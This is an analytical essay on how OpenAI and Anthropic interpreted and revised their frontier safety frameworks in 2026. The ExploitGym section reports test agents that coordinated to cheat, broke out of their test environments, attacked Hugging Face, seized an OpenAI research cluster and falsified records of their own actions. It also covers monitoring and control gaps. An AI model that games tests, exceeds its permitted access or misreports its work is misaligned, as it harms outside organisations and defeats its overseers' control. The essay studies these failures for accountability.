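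Even if OpenAI made an honest mistake, that excuses little. It expected a model to reach the threshold soon, and it could have changed the framework's text before the launch through the existing procedure, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation to leadership. Instead it resolved the doubt in its own favour, and no outside body could overrule it. Brittney Gallagher, writing on behalf of The Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that nobody independent settles such disputes before a model ships. A company can therefore escape a commitment without openly breaking or repealing it, as long as the wording allows a second reading.

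OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the problem. Outsiders could raise the complaint largely because OpenAI admitted in the system card that its monitoring was weak and that it lacked an autonomy test. Mowshowitz, who thinks the company broke the law, concedes that it faces punishment partly for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A developer with a vaguer framework and a shorter system card would have been much harder to accuse.

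## Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, then withholds Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, OpenAI kept its rule but interpreted it narrowly, while Anthropic openly repealed one of its own. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February, nineteen days after GPT-5.3-Codex launched, and no longer promised to stop training or releasing models whenever safeguards were missing. Within weeks, Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a wider release came only in June, although the new policy did not require Anthropic to wait.

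### The old pledge and its exception

In the May 2025 version, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The pledge had always had an exception for dangerous rivals, and the exception grew. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

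The exception, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, applied where the rival posed a serious risk to the world and Anthropic would add little to that risk. Using it would still have been embarrassing, because Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic removed the rule before it needed to use the exception.

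### What version 3.0 promises instead

Anthropic now lists safety measures in two columns, one for what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and one for what it thinks all leading developers would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
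| Helping expert teams make new ones | Extend safeguards of that strength to more uses; warn policymakers about the most worrying routes | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, with security that could probably stop theft by states |
| Sabotage by an AI system with wide access | Describe the system, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the system will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
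| Automating the work of top research teams | Pursue goals such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development | Make a strong argument covering hostile states, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

The third row matters most for agents. Anthropic says it expects to meet the recommended standard there too, but it commits only to describing its monitoring. It could comply by honestly reporting that the monitoring was weak. The logging goal in the last row would help investigators reconstruct what an agent had done, but the plan does not require monitors to be able to block an action before it takes effect.

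Anthropic no longer promises the detailed case about misaligned goals that the 2025 policy required, though it recommends that the industry make a similar argument once models are much more capable. The old policy also listed cyberattacks among the dangers under assessment. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 drops all reference to cyber operations without explanation, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

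In return, Anthropic added two kinds of document. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals, such as Anthropic's own testing finding more jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program find together. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will grade its progress publicly and try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must disclose more in it than in a system card. It must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain why the benefits justify that risk, and say where its practice has departed from the previous report. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, including any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little danger because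 rivals' models already pose the same danger (a marginal risk analysis), it must compare its safeguards with theirs and say what it has done to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report.

This does make Anthropic more open about models it uses internally. A reader of a Risk Report could learn that Anthropic considers its own agents dangerous and is running them anyway. Under the old policy, the company would have had to argue that they were safe enough, or stop. But Anthropic writes the report and chooses the redactions, and an outside review is required only when the report covers a model at the automated research threshold and leaves out information a safety researcher would need.

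### Where a promise to delay survives

Appendix A, on competitors, contains what is left of the pledge. It describes three scenarios, and Anthropic promises to delay in two of them.

In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will match it soon. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

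In the second scenario, every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that strong argument itself. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions reduce risk as much as theirs do. In the third, a single competitor has found a significantly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but it will "not necessarily" delay.

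These promises do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would not have to delay in that case, because it would have no lead and its rivals would not all be careful. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to hold back unless it could point to a reckless rival. Now it has no duty to hold back until it has strong evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack enough information to tell which scenario applies.

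The promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research. An agent could be extremely good at breaking into computers and still fall well short of that threshold. Appendix A would then not apply, even if Anthropic were a year ahead of everyone else.

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the following four and a half months. Version 3.1, of 2 April, added that Appendix A does not prevent a pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider" one to make its models safer. The company described the change as mostly a clarification, which seems right because the earlier text had not forbidden a pause and strongly considering one does not commit Anthropic to it. Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Trust its new powers over outside reviews.

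Version 3.3, of 26 May, rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It had covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers models that can replace a world-leading specialist through the whole process of designing and deploying a weapon, with damage comparable to COVID-19's or worse. The new threshold requires a more capable model but less damage, so it is hard to call it simply looser. The change came shortly before Anthropic's June release, much as the earlier security edit came eight days before Claude Opus 4. It mattered less this time, because a model over the threshold would have required only ASL-3-strength safeguards on a wider range of uses.

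The July revision, version 3.4, weakened one check and strengthened another. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, partly so they could object if the public version hid too much. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. It must also disclose every redaction in the public version.

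### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. One was that its tests were much less decisive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models existed by the time such a study was finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and rivals to act, but an uncertain finding persuaded few people.

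The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and were prioritising growth and competitiveness. The third was that the higher levels of the old policy might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND says that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought that meeting such requirements in time would mean pausing development, potentially for years.

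Karnofsky also argued that the pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, so staff had a strong reason to find that it had not. He said he had felt that pressure, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. This is the best argument for the rewrite, because a rule will fail when it is most needed if it biases the assessment that triggers it. OpenAI had a similar incentive with GPT-5.3-Codex, since it would have had to add safeguards if it had found the model autonomous.

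Version 3.0 reduces this pressure but does not remove it. Anthropic still determines whether a model is highly capable, and a finding that it is can still trigger an outside review and a delay under Appendix A.

The broader argument is that AI development is a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint helps only if others show it too. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training. If one careful developer stops, the argument goes, careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation had "not yet arisen", but it thought a conflict between the pledge and the race was likely and was preparing for it.

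### When one company's pause lowers the risk

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Two developers, Careful and Rival, have agents of similar strength. Over the next year, Careful's agent has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and Rival's has a 6% chance. Because these chances are small, adding them gives a total risk of about 8%. Careful is deciding whether to pause for the year.

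| What happens | Risk from Careful | Risk from Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go ahead | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Careful pauses and Rival does not react | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Careful pauses and Rival speeds up | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Careful pauses and Rival slows down too | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Careful limits its agent to a few vetted users | 0.5% | 6.5% | 7% |

A pause removes Careful's 2 points, so it raises the total only if it adds more than 2 points to Rival's risk. It could do that if Careful's customers move to Rival and pay for faster development, or if Rival stops trying to match Careful's safeguards. Karnofsky thinks this reaction is likely, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. People who favour a pause hope it would alarm governments or shame Rival into slowing down. Anthropic doesn't estimate the size of either effect in its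 policy or its announcement, so its argument shows that a pause can backfire, but not that it usually would.

The result also depends on Careful's own risk. If its agent had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a pause would backfire only if Rival's risk rose by more than 10 percentage points. The case for carrying on weakens as a company's own model becomes more dangerous, unless the rival's likely reaction grows just as fast.

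Whether a pause reduces risk also depends on the kind of danger. Kaplan said that Anthropic did not want to stop when it was "not actually contributing any additional risk". That can be true of misuse. If someone who wants help with a weapon can get it from Rival, a pause by Careful may only send them there, and the 2 points move instead of disappearing. But an agent that breaks out of Careful's own servers adds to any danger from Rival's agent. If Careful cannot supervise its agent, switching it off removes that added danger whatever Rival is selling, although Rival might speed up in response. The collective-action argument is therefore weakest for the internal use of poorly supervised agents.

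Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real and mildly favour the rewrite. They compare three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to describe any extra risk as small. But they also think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because an unfavourable Risk Report will not bring the public scrutiny that breaking an explicit promise would have brought.

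They also describe intermediate promises that Anthropic could have made, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its roadmap, or a requirement that the board approve the deployment of any model above a certain ability. Such promises would be a small burden and would not depend on what rivals do. A promise to keep an agent off internal work until someone can stop it in time would be a larger one, but the example suggests that it would withstand the collective-action argument better than a general pause.

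### The people who relied on the pledge

Many critics accepted that a unilateral pause might be a mistake. They objected that Anthropic had benefited from people believing it would pause, and Mowshowitz collected the evidence for this. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. When someone complained that the first version did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such complaints lazy.

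Hubinger later said that he had been defending the clarity of the lines and had not claimed that they would never move. The policy always allowed amendments, which supports him on that narrow point. But someone who hears that a company "commits to pausing" under stated conditions will reasonably assume that the company expects to pause if those conditions occur.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, said Anthropic had used that impression to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that much of the early text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. He agreed that the policy had played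 some part in recruitment, but disputed the point about regulation, saying the early commitments were meant to show governments a model they could turn into law.

Karnofsky was less persuaded because he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. Private conversations are hard to document, so the lack of detail is not strong evidence that nobody relied on them, but it makes the harm difficult to measure.

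Thomas's account of the timing is more damaging than the old quotations. He said that from January 2025 staff could read early discussion of something like the new approach. Anthropic then published the May 2025 version, with its "public commitment not to train or deploy". The company had not yet decided to drop the pledge, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement. But Anthropic kept presenting the pledge to the public without qualification while people inside were seriously considering removing it. It could have said in May 2025 that the pledge was under review.

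Announcing the change before any model forced Anthropic to make it was still better than waiting. Habryka thinks Anthropic broke a promise, but also that it was right to abandon an unworkable policy. These views are compatible, because a company can have good reasons to withdraw a promise and still owe something to the people who trusted it. At the least, it owes them care in using the word "commitment", and Habryka objected when Thomas soon used "committed" for the new reporting duties.

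Other critics argued that the pledge never constrained Anthropic, because the company withdrew it before it required any sacrifice. This seems right about the pause itself. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic never stopped training because of the pledge. It removed the pledge while its leaders thought that models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said that, with one partial exception at DeepMind, he could not recall a company keeping a promise to do something expensive for safety when the time came.

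But the threat of a pause probably did help produce the ASL-3 classifiers. Karnofsky said that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the old policy, because the work needed help from busy teams across the company. He attributed most of that effect to a publicly declared goal that leadership supported, and expects the roadmap to work similarly, through embarrassment and performance reviews. He admitted that this is a weaker threat than having to stop training. The roadmap may therefore work well for affordable projects but badly for safeguards that would delay a profitable model, where the old pledge was supposed to matter most.

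Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models, told TIME in comments quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He liked the new reports, but feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Under the old pledge, Anthropic was supposed to wait if the abilities of its models, including agents, outran the safeguards.

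### Restraint without a rule

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview soon after dropping its pledge to pause. Its policy did not require it to hold the model back, whatever danger it had in mind. The policy's table of thresholds did not cover cyberattacks. For biological weapons, the table's column for Anthropic itself called for classifiers and security controls of a kind the company already used. For sabotage, it called for a published description. Only Appendix A required a delay, and only if a model had reached the automated research threshold and either Anthropic was clearly ahead or all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures.

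The older policy, from 2025, came closer to describing what Anthropic did. In it, Anthropic said that for models with advanced cyber abilities it would consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" (giving some users more access than others, or releasing a model in stages). A limited release in spring followed by a wider one in June is a phased deployment. But Anthropic had promised only to consider this, so a stricter reading of the policy would not have forced the decision either.

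This gives some support to Karnofsky's argument that a flexible policy would let a careful company respond to dangers that a rigid policy had failed to foresee, since Anthropic showed restraint that neither version of its rules required. It also weakens the claim that no company can hold back unless its rivals do too. Anthropic gave up some sales for weeks even though its rivals were not required to do the same. Its choice roughly matches the last row of the two-developer example, where a company lowers its own risk and keeps its competitive position.

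Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview without having promised to, so the decision does not show that its policy binds. Its reason could have been concern for the public, fear of blame for an attack, a shortage of chips to serve more customers, or the prestige of having a model too dangerous to sell widely. Each of these would have produced the same limited access. Habits formed under the old policy might also have contributed, which would be an indirect success for the pledge, but an outsider has no good way to separate their effect from that of the other reasons.

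Limiting customers' access also does not restrict internal use. Anthropic's staff could have worked with the model throughout, and under the policy the company only had to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determined that an internal model posed significantly greater risks than those it had already covered.

On 1 April, Mowshowitz wrote that he had more hope for AI companies taking a stand now than for promises to take one later. He was thinking of Anthropic's recent dispute with the US Department of War, but the remark also fits the limited release. He also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost. A limited release does not meet that test, because a company can restrict who uses a model and keep developing.

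Another model, Claude Fable 5, launched in June, and access to it was then suspended for about 18 days. If Anthropic made that decision, it would be a second case of the company showing restraint that no rule required, since the 2026 policy, unlike the 2025 one, sets no conditions for withdrawing a released model. If a government made it, the suspension would be evidence of what outside authority can achieve, but would say little about Anthropic's own willingness to hold back.

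Discretion has another drawback, even when a company uses it well. A rule for Mythos Preview would have set a condition for giving more people access, such as a monitor that blocked a certain share of attacks in testing. The policy contained no such condition, so it gave outsiders no standard for judging whether the model was ready in June or Anthropic had simply waited long enough.

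## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during an internal test

Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview controlled what customers could do with it, but a model can also cause harm before its developer decides whether to release it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack, so its promises about release did not apply to that model. Its Preparedness Framework also set few rules for the test.

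### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it got in. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do for an attacker, so it reduced their refusals and ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests from customers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI (2026) described as even more capable.

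OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use did not allow a break-in. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered how to exchange messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents joined in and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

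The agents divided up the work, and one gave out hundreds of assignments. They reached the open internet, ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that noticed they were going beyond their task and carried on. It also quotes a few that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". From 13 to 19 July, agents also moved through OpenAI's network until they had full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or its customers' data.

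### How the attack came to light

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI received the alert that led it to the attack on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

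OpenAI could have found out much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. In May, agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet, and an internal team saw some of this late that month. In early July, agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. They fixed the immediate security problems and let the tests resume. OpenAI has since been writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, so the earlier rules were probably too vague.

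### What the agents were after

In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions from its database. METR found instead that they seemed to have attacked it mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the published description of ExploitGym, and concluded that the scoring program would check how they got the flag and reject one obtained by cheating.

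OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their score.

OpenAI's August account is closer to METR's. OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but it also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the right flag because they were worried about the scorer. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, Fortune (2026) reported. In all three accounts, the agents had no wish to damage Hugging Face. That is little comfort about containment, because they still broke into two companies' systems in pursuit of a test score.

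METR's conclusion about motive relies on what the agents wrote in their messages and private reasoning. This is good evidence, because hundreds of agents had no obvious reason to invent the same false motive. But the three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent only six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

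OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, and the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's response were all out of scope. So METR could establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had followed its framework. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, although METR says the report omits nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes the omission. METR took no payment, but admitted that some of its edits reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in.

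A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself later called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work.

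### The level of the models

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, and says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore almost certainly counted as High. OpenAI's main posts about the incident do not give a level for the research model, but if it was more capable than Sol, it should also have counted as at least High. It was not officially Critical, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later model, Astra, as the first the company designated Critical.

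It is harder to say whether the research model should have been rated Critical. A model qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In July, agents found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems and combined them into an attack that no human directed. But hundreds of agents pooled their work and used an enormous amount of computing power. The framework describes what "the model" can do, and does not say whether a large group of copies working together counts. It is also debatable whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target in the sense OpenAI meant.

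On 28 July, OpenAI promised to take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the framework. In its post of 26 August, OpenAI did not say whether either had reconsidered the model's level. The level matters because the framework requires much more during testing at Critical than at High.

| Stage | High in cybersecurity | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Security controls | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards; then those safeguards throughout |
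| Large-scale internal deployment | Security controls; safeguards against a misaligned model | The same as for training and testing |
| Release to customers | Security controls; safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, both before release and during development |

### Where the commitment was silent

At the High level, the security controls were the only safeguards clearly required during a test. They include isolating workloads, limiting access and having staff on call day and night to respond to incidents "rapidly". Eight days is not rapid, and the warnings in May make the delay look worse. But the framework sets no time limit, and an attacker exploiting previously unknown flaws can defeat good controls, so the incident does not prove that OpenAI broke this rule.

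The safeguards against a misaligned model were the ones designed for this danger, but the framework requires them only for "large-scale internal deployment". Tens of thousands of agents is large-scale by any ordinary standard, so whether the requirement applied depends on whether a test counts as deployment.

The framework does not define "deployment". It covers "significant agents deployed only internally", and OpenAI can also choose to apply it to a model still in development if the company forecasts a severe risk. In a November 2026 post, OpenAI separates research, where it trains and tests models in sandboxes, from internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work. By that distinction, the July test was research, so the safeguards were not required. This is probably also the more natural reading of the 2025 text, which has separate rules for development and deployment.

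In February, OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need these safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. It would be hard to argue the same about these models after an attack that lasted several days, but OpenAI did not need to if the test did not count as a deployment.

The framework also made the test more dangerous, because it calls for a version of the model that hardly ever refuses but sets no specific rule for guarding that version during the test. Safeguards depend on the model's level, which the Safety Advisory Group decides partly from the results of such tests. A new model can therefore undergo its most dangerous test before anyone has decided what safeguards it needs.

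OpenAI said in July that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off because it was testing cyber ability. That justifies removing refusals and blocking classifiers, which would lower the score, but it doesn't justify leaving out a monitor that alerts staff when agents leave the test environment. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests.

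OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When the company replayed the recorded activity, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT customers could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during the test. These are OpenAI's own results. The company expanded its monitoring after learning what had gone wrong, so the monitoring would probably do less well against unfamiliar misbehaviour.

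If the estimates are even roughly right, OpenAI had already built much of what it needed, unlike the hypothetical company whose monitor would not be ready until September. It had done so mainly to protect customers and its own coding work, and no clear rule required it to use the same protection in its tests.

### The pauses in July and August

After the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided case by case which could restart. It shut down the research model and encrypted it. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

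| What OpenAI did | Whether the framework required it |
|---|---|
| Stopped risky research runs and checked them one by one | Not specifically, though the security controls include a general duty to respond to incidents |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Not for the models in the July test; possibly for Astra |
| Held back its largest run until 28 August | Not for the models in the July test; possibly for Astra |
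| Required monitoring of all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Not at High |
| Promised a review by the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee | A review of the safeguards, yes |

The last row contains the clearest duty. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework requires OpenAI to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but not to stop training in the meantime.

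Astra complicates the answers on the two-week pause and the largest run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to the framework's rule on halting development of Critical models. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September it wrote that the pause followed the incident and was meant to secure its training systems. The company's posts do not give the pause's start date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it came before the finding about Astra.

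OpenAI reported that the measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. But its agents had just broken into another company and taken over part of OpenAI's own network, so it had strong reasons to stop and repair its systems even if its framework hadn't required it. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will slow down after an accident, but they don't do much to show that its capability-linked commitments made it do so. The pauses were also partial, since smaller-scale training continued.

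OpenAI had paused a model's internal use once before without a clear requirement to do so. That model, trained for long tasks, had failed in unexpected ways. OpenAI published its account of the model on 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face. Before giving employees limited access again, it had built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment over long tasks, added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions, and given users more ways to see and control what the model was doing.

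That pause was probably more impressive than the August one, because OpenAI was responding to behaviour seen in limited internal use, not to a public break-in. But it kept those safeguards off during the ExploitGym runs. A framework that covered tests could have required OpenAI to keep them on.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic then found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests, which dated back to April, were misconfigured, and that the breaches affected three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Misconfiguring a test is a more ordinary mistake than failing to contain agents trying to escape. But Anthropic disclosed the breaches only on 30 July, after OpenAI's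 announcement, and had apparently not recognised some of them for months.

In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, did not require this either. Anthropic could have mentioned the weak supervision of its tests in a Risk Report and continued testing.

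Neither company's framework clearly required it to have a working monitor in place before testing an agent's ability to hack. Both companies responded with pauses they designed themselves, after their models had already entered other organisations' systems.

### The framework since the incident

OpenAI does not appear to have published its promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of its safety posts, showed no revised version among its latest entries on 10 November. The post of 18 November sets out rules for research, internal deployment and release but does not announce a new framework. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October, but that document describes how models should behave, not when the company must hold one back.

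OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its separate document for legal duties, on 28 May. In that form, it came too late to govern the February dispute, but it was public when the July test began. The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing its most serious risks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

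The April 2025 framework therefore still seems to be in force, but OpenAI has set out newer and stricter rules in blog posts. Under one of these rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The rule is far more specific than the framework's promise to respond "rapidly", and it covers training and testing as well as internal use.

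But a rule in a blog post is easier to drop than one in the framework. The Safety Advisory Group has to review proposed changes to the framework, and employees can formally report violations of it. OpenAI has not clearly given its new rules either protection. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it designated Astra Critical on 1 September, before the update was finished.

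There is some doubt about who will do this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

The new monitoring seems to have improved OpenAI's response. In September, a model in training reached the live internet, which led to another pause. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. But OpenAI could switch that monitoring off during its next test of a model rated High without clearly breaking the framework.

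## GPT-6 Astra: a release at the Critical level, and a successor held back

OpenAI's framework is stricter about training and testing once a model is rated Critical in cybersecurity, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. Before the end of the month, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor.

### From suspicion to release

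Tests in early August showed that Astra was much better at hacking than OpenAI's earlier models. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. It designated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

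When OpenAI could not rule out that ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, it launched the model with that label. With Astra, it waited 25 days between voicing its doubt and applying the Critical label. The delay matters because OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. If doubt is enough to trigger that rule, OpenAI should have stopped work on Astra on 7 August, unless the controls it listed that day already counted as adequate. They included isolated test environments, encrypted weights and limits on network access, but OpenAI gave no standard in that list that any of them had to meet. If only the formal label triggers the rule, it took effect on 1 September, when the safeguards were ready and development no longer had to stop.

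OpenAI paused a good deal of training that summer, so the two readings would have led to similar results this time. But another company could use the second reading to keep training while it finished its safeguards, and announce the designation only when it was ready to comply.

In its 1 September post, OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It gives no original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 27 days was delay.

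### How Astra met the definition

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats from the framework:

1. Without human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them.
2. Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

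A hardened system has extra protections that make an attack difficult even when the software contains a flaw.

OpenAI began with automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. The company discounted this result because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded in up to 31.5% of attempts, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

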